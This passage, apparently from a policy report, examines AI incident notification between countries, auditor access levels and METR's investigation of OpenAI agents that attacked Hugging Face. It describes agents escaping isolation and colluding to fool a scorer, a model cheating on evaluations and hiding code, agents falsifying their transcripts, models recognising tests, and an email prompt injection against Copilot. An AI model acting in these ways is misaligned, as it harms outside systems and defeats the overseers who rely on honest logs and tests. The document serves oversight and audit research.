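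This separation is not perfect. If only a secret tap could have recorded the exact minute of the login, even giving the time would expose the tap, so A might have to write "overnight" instead. A notice with too little detail may also fail, because a security team that receives six addresses from an unnamed source may reasonably take it for a hoax.

AISI's public account of its July incident gave the date, the warning sign its staff noticed, and the permissive conditions of the test, all of which can be compared across incidents. Other testers can look for the same sign in their own systems, and an attacker gains little from learning that a government laboratory watches for unusual outgoing data.

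If A and C are rivals, the entry on intent matters most. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if agents accessed sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Calling the incident an accident would not be enough, because a government that had ordered an attack would say the same.

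An early warning is easier to believe than an explanation sent after a complaint, because a deliberate attacker would lose most of its advantage by alerting the victim. Suppose C thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that A would send an explanation after C complained in 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks. If C receives an explanation, it should put the probability of an accident at 80 in 120, or 67%. Now suppose that in 40% of accidents but only 2% of attacks, A would warn C before C noticed anything. After such a warning, the probability of an accident is 40 in 42, or 95%. The figures are invented, but they show why the US-China channel needs a response time. If the sender waits until it has finished a thorough analysis, the recipient may already have found the intrusion and drawn its own conclusion.

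### Which incidents should cross a border

If governments sent each other a diplomatic warning about every stray agent, officials would soon ignore them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, published in April 2026, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for sorting incidents into three categories. "Escalate" means that an incident requires international coordination, "alert" that it warrants shared information or help, and "discard" that no international response is necessary. They tested the criteria on ten cases but did not include the Medicare intrusion, which makes it a useful further test.

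| Criterion | Applied to the Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Yes, according to OpenAI's records |
| 2. Does an exclusion apply, such as military use? | No |
| 3. Did a model help with a mass-casualty weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Depends on the meaning of "lose control" |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Possibly; OpenAI is best placed to say |
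| 5. Has recognised harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? | Unauthorised access, but no evidence of severe harm |
| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Arguably, since the agent's records were in the United States |
| 7. Is there irreversible harm with effects across borders? | No evidence of it |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere? | Yes; other government portals could have similar flaws |

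If a developer is in control as long as it can shut the agent down, criterion 3 does not apply and the result is an alert. A stricter reader could argue that a company that took 54 days to document an intrusion by its own agent was not in control of it, so criterion 3 requires immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert to a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent, which suggests that they would take the first, narrower view.

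Criterion 4 could change the result, because an assessor would judge the severity of the Medicare intrusion and the Hugging Face attack together if they had the same cause, and might escalate the pair. Australia could not make that comparison, and in June it could not have applied any of the criteria. OpenAI could have applied them as soon as it documented the intrusion, and doing so would have justified an alert weeks before it sent its email.

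Gomez and colleagues found that gaps in what anyone can detect, or in how people define harm, affect the final decision. For particularly dangerous events, they would not wait for proof of harm, and they point to the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of a single case of smallpox. For ordinary disruption, they cite EU rules that set measurable thresholds for financial firms, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. The United States and China could agree on similar thresholds without agreeing on a theory of AI risk.

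The test was small, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them. They classified five of the ten cases as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The discarded cases included an alleged ricin plot and military AI targeting, which was discarded because of the scope exclusion. Leaving out military AI would be an awkward gap in a channel between two nuclear powers. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, which governments are least likely to overlook anyway.

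### What companies and institutes exchange

Companies have had their own channel since March 2025, when members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. They may share information about exploitable flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or acting autonomously.

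The agreement lets recipients use the information for safety and security work, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents, but not to build a better competing product. Unlike originator control, which restricts who else may see information, these rules restrict how recipients use it. They address the worry that sharing information could help a commercial rival. The Forum also designed the arrangement to comply with competition law.

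The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples that outsiders could check. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Google shared what it learned in late July about the Gemini intrusions. All four developers whose test incidents involved the contractor Irregular are members, so sharing would have let the others check their own tests for the same fault weeks before the public heard. If Google did not share the information, the agreement failed in a case it seems well suited to. The Forum hopes to add other developers and explore sharing with governments.

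Government institutes also work together, though mostly on methods. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and share research findings. AISI also publishes many of its testing tools for anyone to use, which is easy to do because they reveal little about any particular model. Results from an unreleased American model are more sensitive, and AISI's access to such models depends on keeping the trust of the developer and the US government.

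The British-Australian research cooperation agreement was less than a month old when the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. The agreement could help Australia test a model for the same behaviour, but it did not require anyone to warn Australia of the intrusion. An agreement to share incident notices would need a named contact in each country who can reach the owner of an affected server.

### An international registry

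On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee incident reporting. CNA reports that the body would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, with the registry eventually becoming public. The scientists also wanted frontier models kept off outside networks at first. They argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

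Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters four days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her claim is defensible within the EU, where the European AI Office can demand information and act on what it finds. But EU law gave Australia no right to be informed by OpenAI, and Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent duty on developers elsewhere in their sample. Existing law may therefore be enough for the EU but leave most other affected countries dependent on companies choosing to inform them.

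Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The misconfigured Gemini test fits that description well. His diagnosis is also a fairly good argument for a registry, because engineers find recurring faults by comparing failures, and a registry would let them do this across companies. His view is a stronger objection to treating each escape as evidence that humanity is about to lose control of AI than it is to a registry.

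A registry would need information from AI developers, and most of the leading developers are American. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so the US government is unlikely to order American companies to report to an international body. Without such an order, the registry would depend on voluntary reports and have the same gaps as the schemes the scientists criticise.

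The registry could start with the affected parties instead. Hospitals, public agencies and website operators own their logs and can describe what they saw without permission from the US government. If three countries submitted the same source address in one week, the registry could show them that they shared a problem before any developer came forward. It could not help with an intrusion the victim never noticed, as in the Medicare case.

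## What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

An auditor can examine evidence that the victims of an incident never see, but only as much as the developer allows. One auditor may only be able to send questions to a model, while another can inspect its internal computations and interview the people who approved its release. In the hospital case, even an auditor with nearly every kind of access would struggle to rule out a second break-in.

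### From published documents to internal records

If a developer promises in its published safety framework to get an outside review before every release, anyone can check whether the system card for a new model (the report published alongside it) mentions one. But Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A reader can't check, for example, whether the company ran thirty tests and reported only the ten with favorable results.

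With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. A single break-in on a mock login page proves that the behaviour is possible, but 500 pages without a break-in don't prove that the agent is safe, because the auditor may not have thought to build the page that would trigger one.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who sees only outputs can't separate the parts of a system. At the time, outside audits of leading models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and brief documentation. When a system refuses to explain an attack, a filter may have blocked the request, and the model itself might be able to answer it. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

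*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries are easy to repeat, work regardless of the model's internal structure, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also describes the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is harder to believe now that researchers have measured how well models recognise tests.

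Practice has moved part of the way since then. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels to match the Code's wording, from black-box access with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information. It found that evaluators still often had no access to a model's internals and had days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

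Some evaluators now also receive the model's chain of thought, which can show whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it declined to try. This matters when a company cites a low score as proof that the model is harmless. But the chain of thought may not include every reason for the failure.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and train it further. The auditor can then check whether an ability the model doesn't show is absent or only hidden. For example, if the model refuses to write attack code, the auditor can fine-tune it (train it briefly on a few examples) and see whether the ability appears. The auditor can also calculate which changes to an input would weaken the refusal, instead of guessing.

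Companies fear, with some reason, that deep access will expose their designs. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees only the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out details of its size and architecture. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the model's weights. But even full access to one model isn't enough for an auditor to determine whether the company ran that model in the hospital case, or what its staff did when the first alarm went off.

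Answering those questions requires training records, run logs, decision papers and interviews, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. A log could show that the agent in the hospital was an internal build, and meeting minutes could show that a manager had waived a network check the week before. With such records, an auditor can verify that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, but can't confirm from the records alone that they are complete. Outside investigators had some of this access at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but pre-release evaluations seldom include it.

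### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because few readers of an audit report could work out what a given mixture of access, time and trust proves. The AALs describe how much confidence the finished audit deserves. That depends partly on what an evaluator may see, which Charnock and colleagues' levels describe, but also on how long the auditor worked and how much of the company the audit covered.

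| Level | Access and time | What the auditor still takes on trust | What the audit can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an API, with chain of thought and with filters on or off; a little internal information | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
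| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, internal safety documents, interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full view of all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
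| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In the hospital case, an AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that the agent tries leaked passwords. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests, confirm that the tested model was the one customers use, and read a sample of logs. Neither auditor would be likely to find a second break-in that the company had deliberately hidden.

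The two higher levels are meant to expose such a company, but Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is making sure the auditor has seen everything relevant. Disabling a safety feature takes a moment, and an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Either act can have serious consequences and leave almost no trace in the files an auditor receives. To be confident that no unreported model exists, the auditor would have to account for nearly all the company's computing power.

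High assurance also has to last, so the auditor needs monitoring that catches such changes as they happen. The records that would convince a sceptical outsider tend to be the ones the company or its government most wants to protect. Cryptographic methods might eventually prove facts about a model without revealing it, but early trials used only small models.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they called both dates uncertain. They also expected it to be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. By June, OpenAI had told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, of incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Auditors can therefore no longer assume that only people will try to hide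 things from them, although these incidents don't prove that a model can defeat an audit, since OpenAI caught the attempts.

### Cost, independence and who pays

Cost is a serious objection to audits only for small companies. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would take at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer that California counts as large. Brundage and colleagues concede that a start-up might decide not to launch its product if it had to pay even $300,000. They expect automation and reusable tools to lower prices, but think auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

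Auditing is limited more by a shortage of people than of money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred full-time staff worldwide specialise in external assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues propose formally accrediting auditors and training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills, to do part of the work.

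The shortage of experts makes independence harder, because many of them own shares in frontier companies, and former employees of private companies can't easily sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would let people who had recently left a developer do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. This is a compromise, since the people who best understand a company's logs may also have the most to lose from an unfavorable report.

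Auditors also depend on their clients for income. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and charged them equally, would need seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There are barely that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher in AI, or that audit firms will need other kinds of work.

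The most criticized arrangement is one in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They want frontier developers to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. They calculate that if each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what big listed companies pay for financial audits. Assessors who worked with a single developer would also have to rotate after a set period.

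Brundage and colleagues share the worry. They say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because the auditor may still hope for the next contract. They list payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy as alternatives, but don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence on which works best. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

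A common fund would still leave developers in control of access. No American state law yet requires an audit of the whole company, so a developer can decline to give its next model to an assessor whose last report it disliked. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure on assessors, and it exists even when the developer pays them nothing. The fund's members would have to agree in advance to a rule that a company must admit whichever assessor the fund selects.

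### What a clean sample proves

If an auditor with access to run logs reads *n* runs, chosen at random from a large archive, and finds no violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/*n*. If a share *p* of all runs broke the rules, the chance of finding no violation in *n* runs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

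With 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.1%. If the developer made 100,000 runs last year, about 100 of them could have been break-ins, and the auditor would still have had a 5% chance of seeing none among the 3,000. This finding is useful to a regulator who feared thousands of break-ins, but much less so to a hospital that wants to know about one particular night.

Now suppose the developer never made 2% of its runs available, perhaps because an internal team kept its logs on a separate system. The auditor drew the sample from the other 98,000 runs, so the 0.1% bound allows about 98 violations among those. All 2,000 missing runs could also be violations, for a total of about 2,098.

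| Runs the auditor reads, all clean | Violations that could remain if no runs are missing | Violations that could remain if 2% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 100 | about 2,098 |
| 6,000 | about 50 | about 2,049 |
| 30,000 | about 10 | about 2,010 |
| Every available run | 0 | 2,000 |

Reading ten times as many runs lowers the bound by 88, while finding the missing logs and sampling from the whole archive would lower it by almost 2,000. An auditor with limited time should therefore look for missing runs before reading more of the available ones. The bill for rented servers is a good place to start, because another company wrote it. If the bill implies about 100,000 runs and the archive contains 98,000, the auditor can ask for the roughly 2,000 that are missing. The bill is less useful for finding short runs, which hardly affect it, so Brundage and colleagues also want protected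 channels, and even bounties, for employees who report that something is missing.

Counting every missing run as a violation may be too strict if the logs were lost in a disk failure, because the missing runs then probably resemble the rest and the true bound is close to 100 again. But the auditor has to establish that this is how they were lost, since a company withholding runs on purpose would start with the ones that went wrong.

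The formula fails when the developer picks the sample, because it requires every run to have the same chance of selection. A developer could hand over 3,000 clean runs whether the archive contained no violations or 50,000, so the auditor learns nothing about the rate. Even an honest engineer trying to choose typical runs might skip the ones that crashed or behaved strangely, and the break-in would be among them. To prevent this, the auditor can get a numbered list of all runs, draw the numbers independently, and only then request the logs.

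The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation they read. If reviewers notice only 80% of the break-ins they read, 3,000 apparently clean runs provide only as much evidence as 2,400 runs reviewed without misses, and the bound on break-ins in the complete archive rises from 100 to 125.

A perfect test score also leaves uncertainty about the true failure rate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If the test had 100 trials, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 0.3% if it had 1,000. Either would be a great improvement on 48%, but a company may run its agents millions of times, so even a low rate could produce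 many failures. In a note dated 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on recognising what a model did. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, shared the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about its internal practices. This access resembles AAL-1 in Brundage and colleagues' scheme.

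METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

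METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. All three figures come from the same runs, and an evaluator who saw only the final scores could have reported the largest one in good faith.

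Cheating sometimes has only a small effect on a score. When Anthropic improved its method for detecting unintended solutions, it found three more in Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic then lowered the published score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Readers can't tell from a score alone how much cheating affected it, so evaluators should also publish the number of attempts they reclassified.

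METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the evaluation's most reassuring conclusion rests partly on information from the company being evaluated. Brundage and colleagues would expect this reliance at AAL-1.

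METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

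Even if both sides behave well under such an agreement, a favourable report is weaker evidence than one from an evaluator free to publish either way, because the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. Readers can allow for this in METR's case because METR disclosed the terms, but they can't when the terms are secret or the company never allowed the evaluation to be published.

### Models that recognise tests

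Evaluators can draw conclusions about real use from a test only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that can tell them apart might behave well only during tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can distinguish the two, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each model a transcript and asked up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need.

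Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, not whether it considers the possibility of a test without being asked or behaves differently as a result. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from what any one company's users send. Li and colleagues also found that a model's verdict depended partly on which company's model had written the transcript. The effect was large enough to change the ranking of models in some comparisons.

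Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Anthropic also reports only modest effects on behaviour for Claude Opus 4.8, but calls the trend worth watching. In a white-box experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but its other behaviour changed little, according to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

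An evaluator who has only the chain of thought will miss some of a model's recognition that it may be in a test. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic looked inside Mythos Preview and found it considering that it might be in a test, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic describes the rates of such awareness in the later Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

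*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. An accountant without enough evidence would do the same. The refusal was more useful to readers than a favourable assessment with a warning in the small print.

Suppose 3,000 tests produce no violation, but the model recognised 80% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in real use. Only the other 600 tests are evidence about real use, so the upper bound from the sampling formula rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the model recognised every test, the tests would give no bound. This is a worst case, and the effects researchers have measured so far are smaller. Logs of real use largely avoid the problem, which gives auditors another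 reason to ask for them.

Better test results may become harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI announced the fall from 48% to 0%. The improvement may well be real, but a model that had learned to recognise this kind of test would get the same score. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether the model had improved or had recognised the test.

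Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse when it thinks it is in a simulation, because it expects no consequences. This is dangerous if the model has mistaken a real system for a simulation. In the Gemini case, the model was already inside the three companies' systems when, by Google's account, it identified them as real.

### When a finding expires

Even a correct finding applies only to the system the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The company may train the model further or change the software around it. Suppose an auditor finds in January that the hospital agent never tries leaked passwords. If the company gives the agent a tool in February that searches the web for login details, the January finding no longer covers what the agent can do, even though the model is the same.

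Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. A material change would automatically suspend or downgrade the audit's conclusion until someone reviewed it. Faster-changing things would be checked more often. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year and major releases and incidents as they occur, while software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour for changes.

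Outsiders can do some of this monitoring. A project called stampr-AI sends queries to companies' public models and looks for changes in their "fingerprints", the statistical patterns in their answers. This could reveal that a company had replaced a model without announcing it. Researchers know much less about whether such methods can detect a new system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) or a new filter. Fingerprinting public models also wouldn't detect a change to an agent that runs only inside the company.

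The hardest part is deciding which changes are material. A developer might change its system dozens of times a month, and an auditor who reopened the audit each time would never finish. Financial auditors can set a threshold in money, but AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. Until they do, an audit report should at least name the version it covers and the dates of the work. If the company replaced the audited version on 20 February and the agent entered the hospital on the 26th, investigators could then see that the audit doesn't apply.

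## What outside investigators established inside AI companies

Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator needs after an incident. The investigator needs the agent's full activity log, with every input and output of the model and the software around it, including times and identifiers. The investigator also needs documentation of the system, including recent changes to it, and details of the tools the agent used, such as how it got access to them and what state they were in before and after.

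Investigators may not be able to establish the cause from logs alone, so they may need to reproduce the incident. In the hospital case, they could give the same version of the agent the same task, remove one web page, and see whether it still tried the leaked password. They would need the model and the same surrounding software. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers prepare secure ways to provide both, for instance on the developers' own premises.

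EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. The public advisories explain what could happen, but Ezell and colleagues could only guess whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Without the logs, the model's reasoning and the history of the patch, an outsider can't tell whether Microsoft removed the cause or only blocked one version of the attack.

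### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software through a specified weakness. Many exercises were impossible by mistake. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into as intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they found a way to exchange messages and looked together for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. They also got online through flaws in shared software and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

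Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found that the intruders were its own agents.

Hugging Face heard from the developer about a week after the attack ended, far sooner than the affected parties in the Medicare and visa cases. But it had detected the break-in itself and announced it, so a public report of an intrusion was already available to compare with OpenAI's alert when the alert went off.

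### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which resulted from this work, sets out the terms of the assessment in unusual detail.

There were three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

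- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What reasoning did they write down?
- Did they conceal anything?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. METR had published its own proposal for such investigations a day before the agreement. The list omits three topics from that proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

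OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data and valued that use at about $400,000.

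The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but it also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could use the model to rerun the incident, a step Ezell and colleagues recommend.

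OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could describe the general scope and terms, and could state at the top whether anything important was missing. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. The private version quoted the agents' chains of thought more than 100 times. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published version to 30 verbatim excerpts, and METR paraphrased others.

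Most of the marked redactions look minor, but they prevent readers from checking some of the figures. METR first estimated that the agents had lost 7.5% of their working time on the board to restarts of their environments. It then judged that figure too high and settled on 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons. METR also warns that it may have rounded some counts in a way it is deliberately not describing. Outside readers can't recalculate these numbers, so they have to trust METR.

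### What they could check

The firmest findings are about what happened on the message board, because the investigators could read the messages and search the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They drew 100 messages at random and identified the likely author of 99 among the agents in their set. One miss in 100 means, at 95% confidence, that agents outside the set wrote no more than about 5% of the messages. METR could therefore state with some assurance that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated. It also had a record of the end of the attack that OpenAI didn't control. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

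The test of 100 messages compares two datasets, both from OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers had built most of the transcript collection by searching for agents that used the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both datasets. METR found some communication outside the board, which it judged from its scans to be a small minority.

OpenAI is the only source for several other statements, which may all be true. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redactions. It described the main model as a research model that it had not intended for release. It also estimated that the copied board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the same software. METR found this estimate plausible but did not investigate it carefully.

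The evidence on how many agents joined the attack, and why, is moderately strong. METR's figure of about 700 attackers comes from an AI model's search of the transcripts. A similar analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' logs, with many given both labels. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely. METR's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked is reasonable, but it has weaker support than the finding that they cooperated.

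The agreement excluded everything else, so METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's inquiry and repair plans were adequate. It also could not examine whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. OpenAI reported attacks on one other service and the use of exposed credentials at several. A company that wanted to know whether it was among them would have to rely on OpenAI to tell it.

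### Three visits, three accounts

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the end of the visit they had about 285, along with a much larger copy of the board that arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August METR proposed a broader set of data, but offered to publish without it as long as the report explained what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the additional data because collecting it would take much longer.

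During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered. The transcripts had been chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from a random sample and could find the author of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages. It concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

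OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. Coverage rose to a little over 90%. OpenAI deserves credit for confirming an awkward result and then acting on it. The test also gave METR a better argument for more data than a general complaint about access, because both sides could calculate the same percentage.

On the last visit, the investigators learned two things that changed their account considerably. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, had looked like the name of a project stage, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others. The investigators also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Cotra told the New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days.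 If the work had stopped after the two days first offered, METR could have published an honest report that missed both findings.

### AI analysts and falsified records

The investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves in six days. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If the average was three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although the same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents.

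The AI analysts made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One analysis behind a draft chart left out a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could verify. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis tended to be "very credulous", and Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation".

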